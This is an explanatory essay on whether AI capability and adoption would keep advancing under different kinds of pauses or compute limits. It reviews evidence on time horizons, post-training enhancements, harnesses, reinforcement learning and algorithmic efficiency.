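# Would AI progress continue if capability growth slowed or training paused?

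## What is claimed, and what would have to stop

Developers have made artificial intelligence (AI) more capable mainly by training one stronger model after another. Many people who study or build AI expect it to keep advancing, and to keep changing how people live and work, even if no stronger models followed. They argue that existing models can do things few people ask of them, and that programmers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. The chips, released models and known methods would remain, and organisations take years to absorb a new tool. Some go further and conclude that the course of AI is already set.

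Ethan Mollick, who co-directs a research group on generative AI at the Wharton School, stated the claim plainly in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, at the end of 2025. "The change is baked in," he said, and if developers stopped work that day, there would still be "10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out". He was answering a question about how generative AI differs from other new technologies, and said that quantum computing and fusion remain in the future, while about a billion people already use generative models every week.

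He gave no calculation for the ten years, which seems to be an offhand estimate. The figure concerns people and firms adjusting to AI, and he did not address whether the models themselves would improve. In the same interview he said that AI had probably not yet caused large changes in the labour market, so most of the disruption he had in mind still lay ahead.

### How developers make and run a model

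A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and training means adjusting these weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the network predicts what comes next in very large amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Post-training is any later training of the same model. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program or a person can score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score.

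Inference means running the finished model to get output. The weights stay fixed during inference, but a developer can still use more or less computation on each answer. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which often improves their answers to hard problems.

Earlier improvements in AI came largely from pretraining bigger models on more data with more computing power. Since January 2025, gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Both of these sources of improvement would continue if only pretraining stopped.

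All of it takes computing power, or compute. Some compute serves customers. The rest is research compute, which goes to experiments, to running AI systems that do research work, and to training. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use two quantities to describe how training compute turns into capability. C is the amount of computation used in training. A is a multiplier for software efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from each unit of that computation. Capability depends only on the product A × C, which is called effective compute. If better methods double A while C stays the same, the new model is as capable as if the developer had doubled C and kept the old methods.

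Effective compute is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, so it can grow while C stands still. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A has risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who repeated last year's training run with this year's methods would get a result that would have needed about 3.5 times as much compute a year ago. Much of the confidence that progress could continue through a chip shortage is based on estimates like this one. But A rises because researchers run experiments, which also use compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only limit on improving methods, though they call this assumption contestable. If it is correct, the 3.5-fold rate would not last long on a fixed stock of chips.

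### Growth has not slowed

The most widely used measure of frontier capability (what the strongest existing model can do) is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

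METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and the model typically finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

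METR (2026) calculated from its original data that the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and gave the doubling time before METR's update as about four months. Doubling every seven months means growth of a little over threefold a year, while doubling every four months means eightfold. METR also added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its earlier set.

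The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

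A more serious doubt is whether the gains extend to work that is hard to score. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that someone can score, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, Newsroom America reported, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google saw when their own staff used AI for real work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

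Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust claims like "AI can now do a day's work", but a much weaker reason to think that growth has stopped. His complaint is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected, which means it was still growing. Evidence from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points to acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), summarised a METR assessment that put the company's recent rate of advance at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. What would happen if capability growth slowed is therefore a hypothetical question. Some people ask it because they want to bring about a slowdown, and others because they expect money, chips or ideas to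 run short.

### Four things that people call progress

A rise in frontier capability is the most obvious kind of progress. The same capability can also become cheaper. People can get more out of an existing model by giving it tools, prompting it better or writing software around it. AI can also spread as more people and organisations adopt it and adapt their work to it.

These often happen separately. A law firm that adopts a 2025 model in 2027 spreads the use of AI without advancing frontier capability. A lower price makes nothing new possible in principle, but it may make it worth running a model a hundred times on one hard problem and keeping the best answer, which is close to a gain in capability. Measurement also blurs the line between a model's ability and what people get out of it. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of tasks, chooses the surrounding software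 that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fixes spurious failures. Better surrounding software could lengthen an old model's measured time horizon without changing its weights.

The capability overhang is the gap between what existing models could do and what people now get from them. Mollick's ten years are mostly about the spread of AI, while the fear that a pause would fail to hold back dangerous systems is about frontier capability. Either claim could be right even if the other is wrong.

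### Five ways of slowing down

"If AI development stopped" is just as loose. At least five different events could answer to it.

| Kind of slowing | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining pause | New pretraining | Post-training, experiments, inference |
| Training pause | All training, including further training of old models | Research that needs no training, inference |
| Research freeze | All research on capability | Use of existing models |
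| Flat compute | Growth in computing power | Research and training on the chips at hand |
| Plateau | The returns: more inputs bring no more capability | Spending, research and training |

In a recent example of a pretraining pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that the company's research and development continued during the delay. Lifland and his colleagues would prefer something close to a research freeze, a pause in all AI research and development. Under a freeze, engineers could no longer look for surrounding software that makes an old model more capable, but a hospital could still start using that model to work on its records.

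With flat compute, nobody forbids a team that finds a better training method from using it at once to train a stronger model, provided the run fits on the chips it has. In a plateau, the next model is no stronger even if the team finds a better method and buys twice the chips. Both also differ from a pause in what comes afterwards. A pause leaves the gains from larger training runs available for later, whereas a true plateau leaves no such gains. If chips pile up during a pause, developers can scale up quickly once it ends, and writers on AI policy call the size of this possible jump the compute overhang.

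Suppose a developer takes a model that it finished pretraining last year and trains it for months on scored programming problems. A pretraining pause would allow this, but a training pause would not. Post-training like this has been a growing source of recent gains, so a developer could comply with a pretraining pause and still release a stronger model every few months, at least until further training of the old base stopped producing improvements. Evidence that reinforcement learning works well therefore supports the claim that progress would survive a pretraining pause, but has no bearing on whether it would survive a training pause.

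A pause on all training would also end most research into better training methods, because researchers mostly look for them by training small models and comparing the results. Engineers could still work only on tools, prompts and cheaper inference. An actual rule would probably exempt runs below some size, so the amount of research that survived would depend on the threshold regulators set.

### The argument, step by step

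Put in order, the case for continued progress runs like this:

1. Existing models have abilities that people do not yet use.
2. Better software gets more out of a fixed stock of chips.
3. Chips, released models and known methods would remain after a halt.
4. Adoption lags behind capability.
5. So AI would continue to progress.
6. So the course of AI is already set.

The premise about adoption is the hardest to refute. Firms could spend years adopting the models they already have, which requires no research or training, so the premise holds in a pause, a research freeze or a plateau. But adoption only brings wider use, while finding unused abilities in existing models could bring larger gains. A research freeze would reduce those gains, though users would keep making discoveries on their own.

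The argument that models would keep getting stronger relies on better software, but improved methods don't raise frontier capability by much until someone trains a model with them. During a training pause, better software would bring only cheaper inference and better tools. The chips, models and methods left after a halt would produce nothing by themselves. They matter because people could keep using them, with or without permission, and because they would let developers restart quickly.

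AI progress would almost certainly continue in the sense that more people would use AI, but whether models would get stronger depends heavily on the kind of halt. Arguing from slow adoption to stronger models confuses these two claims.

Even if everything earlier in the argument is true, continued progress does not imply a settled course. Progress can continue at very different speeds, in different directions and to the benefit of different people. The course is settled only if no choice still open to governments, developers or users would change it much, and none of the four premises is about that.

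Mollick does not take the step himself. In the interview where he called the change baked in, he also said that the big debate was how to bring AI into work in a way that is good for workers, which would make little sense if the outcome were fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to saying that AI cannot be stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and he argues for slowing down. Lifland thinks Amodei is wrong about pausing, and wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time for a deal with China. They disagree on what to do about the pace of AI, but both assume that people can still change it.

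## How much more existing models can be made to do

The claim that existing models have unused abilities is hard to test directly, because nobody can see an ability until someone has drawn it out. Researchers instead take a finished model, change how people use it or train it a little further, and measure how much its scores rise. Each rise reveals some of these unused abilities, known as the capability overhang, and shrinks the overhang by putting them to use.

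### Cheap improvements to a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys improvements of this sort, which it calls post-training enhancements, and sorts them into five types. Some need fine-tuning, a short further round of training on selected material, and others need no training.

| Type | Example | Worth how much more training compute? | Cost |
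|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 times on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% of training compute |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9 times on some tests | Up to 10 times more per answer |
| Scaffolding | Software that makes a model try, test and revise a program | Over 10 times on one programming test | About 80 times more per answer |
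| Solution selection | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 times on one maths test | 0.05% of training compute; 200 times more per answer |
| Data generation | A model writes coding puzzles and trains on the solutions that work | Over 22 times on one programming test | 0.04% of training compute |

Davidson and colleagues convert every improvement into training compute, because gaining five points on a maths test may be a very different achievement from gaining five on a reading test. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. If an unenhanced model would need training compute C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

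The estimate for solution selection comes from an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on maths word problems. Plain models gave one solution to each problem. Enhanced models generated 100, and a "verifier", a copy of the model trained to judge whether a solution was correct, picked one. An enhanced model with between 6 and 7 billion weights beat a plain model with 175 billion. Both were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much. Since the smaller model did better, the enhancement was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

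Often no small model overtakes a large one, so estimating how much compute an improvement is worth requires an assumption about how scores rise with compute. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on human judgments of every step in a solution, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

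Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used had an incentive to choose tests that suited their methods. The gains were also narrow. Toolformer got no better at translation, even though it had a translation system among its tools. A very large estimate may also mean only that adding training compute does little to improve scores on a particular test. One estimate, for a model with extra maths training, was equivalent to a 1.2-million-fold increase in compute, and Davidson and colleagues regard figures like that as implausible.

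### Better software around today's models

Many people now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it instructions, runs its tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model sees. A language model can't edit a file or run a test without a harness, so the first adequate one makes an enormous difference, but later ones seem to add much less.

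The most careful evidence comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which tested seven models in three harnesses on a standard set of software repairs. It also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13 percent of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, one of the three harnesses, which gives the model only a command line, did as well on average as Claude Code, Anthropic's full commercial product. Changing the model mattered far more. In a single harness, the weakest model passed 11 of the 45 hard tasks and the strongest passed 38.

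Other comparisons had similar results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the command-line harness scored 52.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 percent with the later Claude Opus 4.5. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three models in three harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 2.7 percent of the variation in success, while the choice of harness accounted for 0.3 percent and mostly affected cost.

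Some reports of harness effects are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on one programming test in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Chance probably explains part of such gaps, because most studies run each combination of model and harness only once. Bad connections between the harness and the test explain some of the rest. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness went from 19.1 to 73.4 percent after researchers connected it properly. Fixing a bad connection can therefore bring a large improvement, but it is a one-time gain.

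In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something like a small-scale training pause by running one fixed model in 35 successive releases of the same harness. They found no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The test had only 50 tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a test of about that size misses a difference of a dozen points half the time. It could therefore have missed a modest improvement, but is unlikely to have missed a dramatic one.

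When a new harness still produces a large gain, it usually makes up for some weakness. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a model with very little room for its working record. A harness that shortened old material and responded to stalled work raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. When the model had plenty of room, it performed about equally well with either harness.

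In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Its average accuracy on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs rose from 49 to 91 percent. Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning from the model into ordinary program code written for those tests, and a model that started out stronger gained less. This is a good way to improve cheap models during a pause, but the best model has no stronger one to write its harness.

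### More computation for each question

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can use more computation on a hard question by writing more before it answers. This lets it split the problem into steps, detect a mistake and try another approach. Developers can also run the model many times and keep the best result.

If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2 percent, ten attempts give an 18 percent chance of success and a hundred give 87 percent. Another nine hundred can add at most 13 percentage points. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help. Repeated attempts are also useful only if someone or something can recognise the right answer.

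A typical test mixes problems with very different values of p. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of harder problems, so the score rises in steps while the cost multiplies. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which a small version of the programming system AlphaCode made a million attempts at each problem and beat a version with 100 times the training compute that made a thousand. A longer run doesn't guarantee success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, failed runs were typically 1.6 to 2 times as long as successful ones by the same model in the same harness, probably in part because harder problems take longer.

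A developer pays for training once but pays for this kind of improvement on every question. The maths verifier multiplied the cost of each answer by 200, which may be worth paying for an important theorem but not for sorting email. As prices fall, the expense becomes worthwhile for more questions. During a training pause, people could keep buying better answers this way as long as they had the chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, customers who wanted long runs would have to compete with other customers for them.

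### Reinforcement learning on old base models

Since 2024 developers have come fairly close to testing a pretraining pause. Until around September of that year, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

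OpenAI tried both routes in 2025. GPT-4.5 had a very large pretraining run, but Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-5, released that summer, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks.

Isolating what reinforcement learning added requires comparing two models built on the same base, but companies don't always say which models share one. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, started from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and took between 1 and 30 percent more compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described it as an "upgraded version" of the older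 model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are another pair, but V3 had already learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

If the pairings are right, the gains were large. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o matched what a ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have produced. For the Claude pair, the central estimate is about tenfold, though anything from no gain to a hundredfold is plausible. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Performance improved far more in maths than in creative writing.

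Part of this gain comes from longer output, a form of inference scaling that users pay for with every question. Epoch AI attributes about half of the Claude improvement to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking that comes with it. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer Claude wrote two to three times as much as the older one, so longer output probably accounts for more than half of the improvement.

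Progress across the industry sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup began some months before the first reasoning model appeared, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain it.

This is good evidence that models would keep improving for a while if pretraining paused, but weaker evidence that they would if compute stayed flat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run shrank. The company needed more experiments to make up for less pretraining.

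The improvement took little compute because reinforcement learning started small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining. If post-training starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases make the two equal. By one estimate, developers were increasing it tenfold every four months. Beyond the point where the two are equal, tripling post-training takes about as much compute as tripling the whole total. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than a year.

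Nobody knows how much an old base model would improve if developers fully funded its further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's performance after reinforcement learning can be predicted from its performance in pretraining, which suggests that the base model largely determines how far it can improve. But *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* showed that different training methods level off at different levels of performance, so a better method might improve a base model that seemed to have reached its limit. The past year's rapid capability growth doesn't settle the question, because developers also kept pretraining new models.

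It is also unclear how much of the new ability the base model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at what it could already do from training that expands what it can do, and argues that the name of the method doesn't settle which has happened. If a model already has an ability, users could draw out some of it during a training pause by collecting many answers and checking them, but this would not work for an ability that only further training would create.

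### One model and four thousand problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

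According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. By comparison, Epoch AI roughly estimates that pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million.

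OpenAI did not have to retrain the model for each theorem. Someone only had to give it the problems, and this could continue even during a research freeze. But about nine in ten problems yielded nothing, and a second pass with the same model would probably find fewer new results than the first. The model was also new, so the release shows how much a new model can do when applied widely, rather than how much unused capability remains in older ones.

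Models sometimes fail at tasks they could do because they don't put in enough effort. OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of it served to make the model work hard enough. He also suspects that people missed easy solutions to some problems because the problems had a reputation for being hard. Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* describes models that gave up on a puzzle when they saw that it needed hundreds of moves, although they could easily have written a program to make those moves. A better prompt or harness can make models somewhat more persistent without any training.

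### How much could be left

These gains can't all be multiplied together. If they could, ten enhancements worth a factor of five each would equal nearly ten million times the training compute, which is implausible. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task, though they had little data on combinations. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion weights. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Enhancements for different tasks interfere less with each other. A calculator doesn't make a web browser less useful, so a fixed model could keep becoming useful for more things after its best scores had levelled off.

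Developers also build successful enhancements into their next models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of writing prompts, and developers now train models to do it. A model frozen today would therefore already contain many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues counted in 2023, and the same enhancements would add less to it. They already saw signs of this, as step-by-step prompting gave smaller gains in more recent models. People have kept finding new enhancements after each model came out, so defenders of the overhang can argue that more would follow. But developers couldn't build these into models during a training pause, so users would have to set them up themselves and often pay for them with each answer.

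The strongest version of the claim is that today's models could do far more, perhaps even most of the work of AI research, if skilled people studied them for years. This is very hard to refute because developers replace their best models within months, so few researchers spend long on an old one. Believers can also respond to any failed attempt by saying that nobody has found the right method yet. The claim has a precedent, since in early 2024 no test of GPT-4o's generation with the usual prompts and tools would have revealed how much reinforcement learning was about to add to those models' abilities.

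But a lack of study is just as compatible with a small overhang as with a large one. The 35 harness releases suggest that years of work on the surrounding software might bring little. The precedent also weakens the bold claim, because the large surprise came from more training. It supports expecting large gains from old models in a pretraining pause, but much smaller ones in a training pause. A better test would be to give a strong team one retired model, a fixed amount of compute and several years. Developers have little reason to fund that while newer models keep arriving, but they would have a reason to during a long pause.

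## Better software on the same chips

Developers can improve a finished model only so far, but with a fixed stock of chips they could keep training new models with better methods. Estimates of past growth in software efficiency range from less than twofold a year to about 60-fold. They differ partly because the data is poor and partly because they measure different things.

### Measuring better software

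Researchers estimate how much computation newer methods save by fitting an equation to the training compute, release date and performance of many models, rather than by retraining a leading model every year. In a simple version, performance depends only on ln C + g × t, where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. When t rises by one, ln C can fall by g without reducing performance, so the compute needed to reach a given level falls each year by a factor of e^g.

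*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 0.99 and the yearly factor about 2.7, which people usually round to three.

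The method wrongly assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. If the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, the fit can't cleanly separate the effects of chips and methods. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that this problem could have biased his estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Another method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. This needs fewer assumptions, but each line often rests on only a few models, and some lines imply absurd gains, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Across all the estimates in the review, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

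Ho still concludes that software efficiency has grown several-fold a year, because different methods give at least that rate. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency each year.

Most of these estimates leave out post-training. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put the total at about 4.5-fold a year, including reinforcement learning and similar advances. Ho's own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he warns that his answer might change from day to day.

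### Catching up with an old level

Catch-up progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that already exists. Frontier progress is a rise in the best result anyone can get from a given amount of compute. A developer who wants a stronger model from the same chips needs frontier progress, but most measurements are of catch-up progress.

The highest well-known estimate, 60-fold a year, is explicitly about catch-up. It is based on models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored on an index that averages ten tests. Using the median across capability levels instead of a weighted average gives 16-fold, and results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold. Critics objected that developers may have trained newer models more heavily for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. The analyst's own forecast was about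 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One of the sharpest critics still agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

Followers catch up quickly partly because they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3 percent of its training compute. This saving was possible only because BERT had already been trained. The developer with the world's strongest model has no stronger model to distill, so a thirtyfold saving of this sort does not give it the equivalent of thirty times as many chips.

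The same techniques do help the leaders somewhat. A strong model can write and filter training data for its successor. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year on expert-made data, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) takes this spending as near-proof that better data improves the best models. But how quickly small models catch up is a poor guide to how much the leaders gain. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If the frontier slowed, those models could close the gap and would then have much less to copy.

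### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The estimates have another weakness, which matters more if compute stays flat. They assume that a better method gives the same multiplier at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the two improvements that mattered most.

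The researchers began with ablations. They removed improvements from a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. The model was a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They varied its activation functions, the way it tracks word order, its normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), its learning-rate schedule and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Modern methods together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older type of network, the LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

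Next they trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights for Transformers and 20 million for LSTMs. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the two curves to the size of 2023 training runs gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

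The other scale-dependent improvement concerned how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into size. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found that size and data should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones, and correcting it made training about 3.7 times as compute-efficient at 2023 scale.

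All the remaining improvements contributed about 2.6-fold. The three factors multiply to a gain of roughly 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total, counted in logarithms because the factors multiply. At a small fixed scale, the gain over the whole period was only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in a decade. Tadepalli calculates that the part independent of scale grew by only about 9 percent a year.

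If everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018, found no better method afterwards, and just trained larger models every year, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing, and the usual statistics would have shown years of software progress. Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case with "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. As these models get larger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

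If compute stayed flat, this kind of growth would stop, though developers would keep the full advantage that Transformers give them at today's scale. They could still discover another method with large benefits at scale, and they would have enough chips to benefit from it immediately. But Gundlach and colleagues found only two such discoveries in eleven years. They also point out that such a method can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may need large, expensive runs to notice it.

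The experiments are good evidence that scale matters, but the exact multipliers are less reliable. The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the 2023 figure is for more than 10^22, so it is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, because few researchers have studied how to scale them. The experiments did not vary the training data, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho notes in his Epoch AI review that capability rose over a recent year although training compute hardly grew, which scale-dependence alone can't explain. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

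### What happens at a fixed scale

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the flat-compute case. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and text. In their largest runs, which used 10^19 operations, replacing the oldest data with the newest gave the same improvement as a 12-fold increase in compute, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Updating both from 2019 to 2025 brought a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

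Methods improve on a fixed budget, at roughly half the usual threefold rate. But results from a small budget can understate or overstate the gains at larger scale. Many of the best-known advances in model design keep very large runs stable or let a model handle long documents, and small runs barely benefit from them. Careful data selection, by contrast, probably helps small models more, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from the good text despite the bad. Most of the collections were also selected from the same web crawl, which limits how much more can be gained by sorting it again. Patel and Han did not test text written by AI, which might extend the supply of training text.

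Some of the advances that don't show up in small runs would also be worth less if compute stopped growing. For example, a technique for training across twice as many chips is valuable mainly to a developer that has just doubled its supply.

Another test is how cheaply hobbyists can match an old model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's open-source project nanochat now reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess at the causes: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering that makes better use of the chips, and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is a hundredfold, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate is close to what Patel and Han measured, although it comes from catching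 up to a very old level of capability.

Engineering gains have a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity and no number can take up less than one bit. Engineers may be able to improve a sloppy first version 20-fold, but most of that gain comes early. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set standard in the least time, one entry in 2024 gained 9 percent just from updating a standard software library. Such gains run out, and a trick that sets a contest record may not help a model thousands of times larger.

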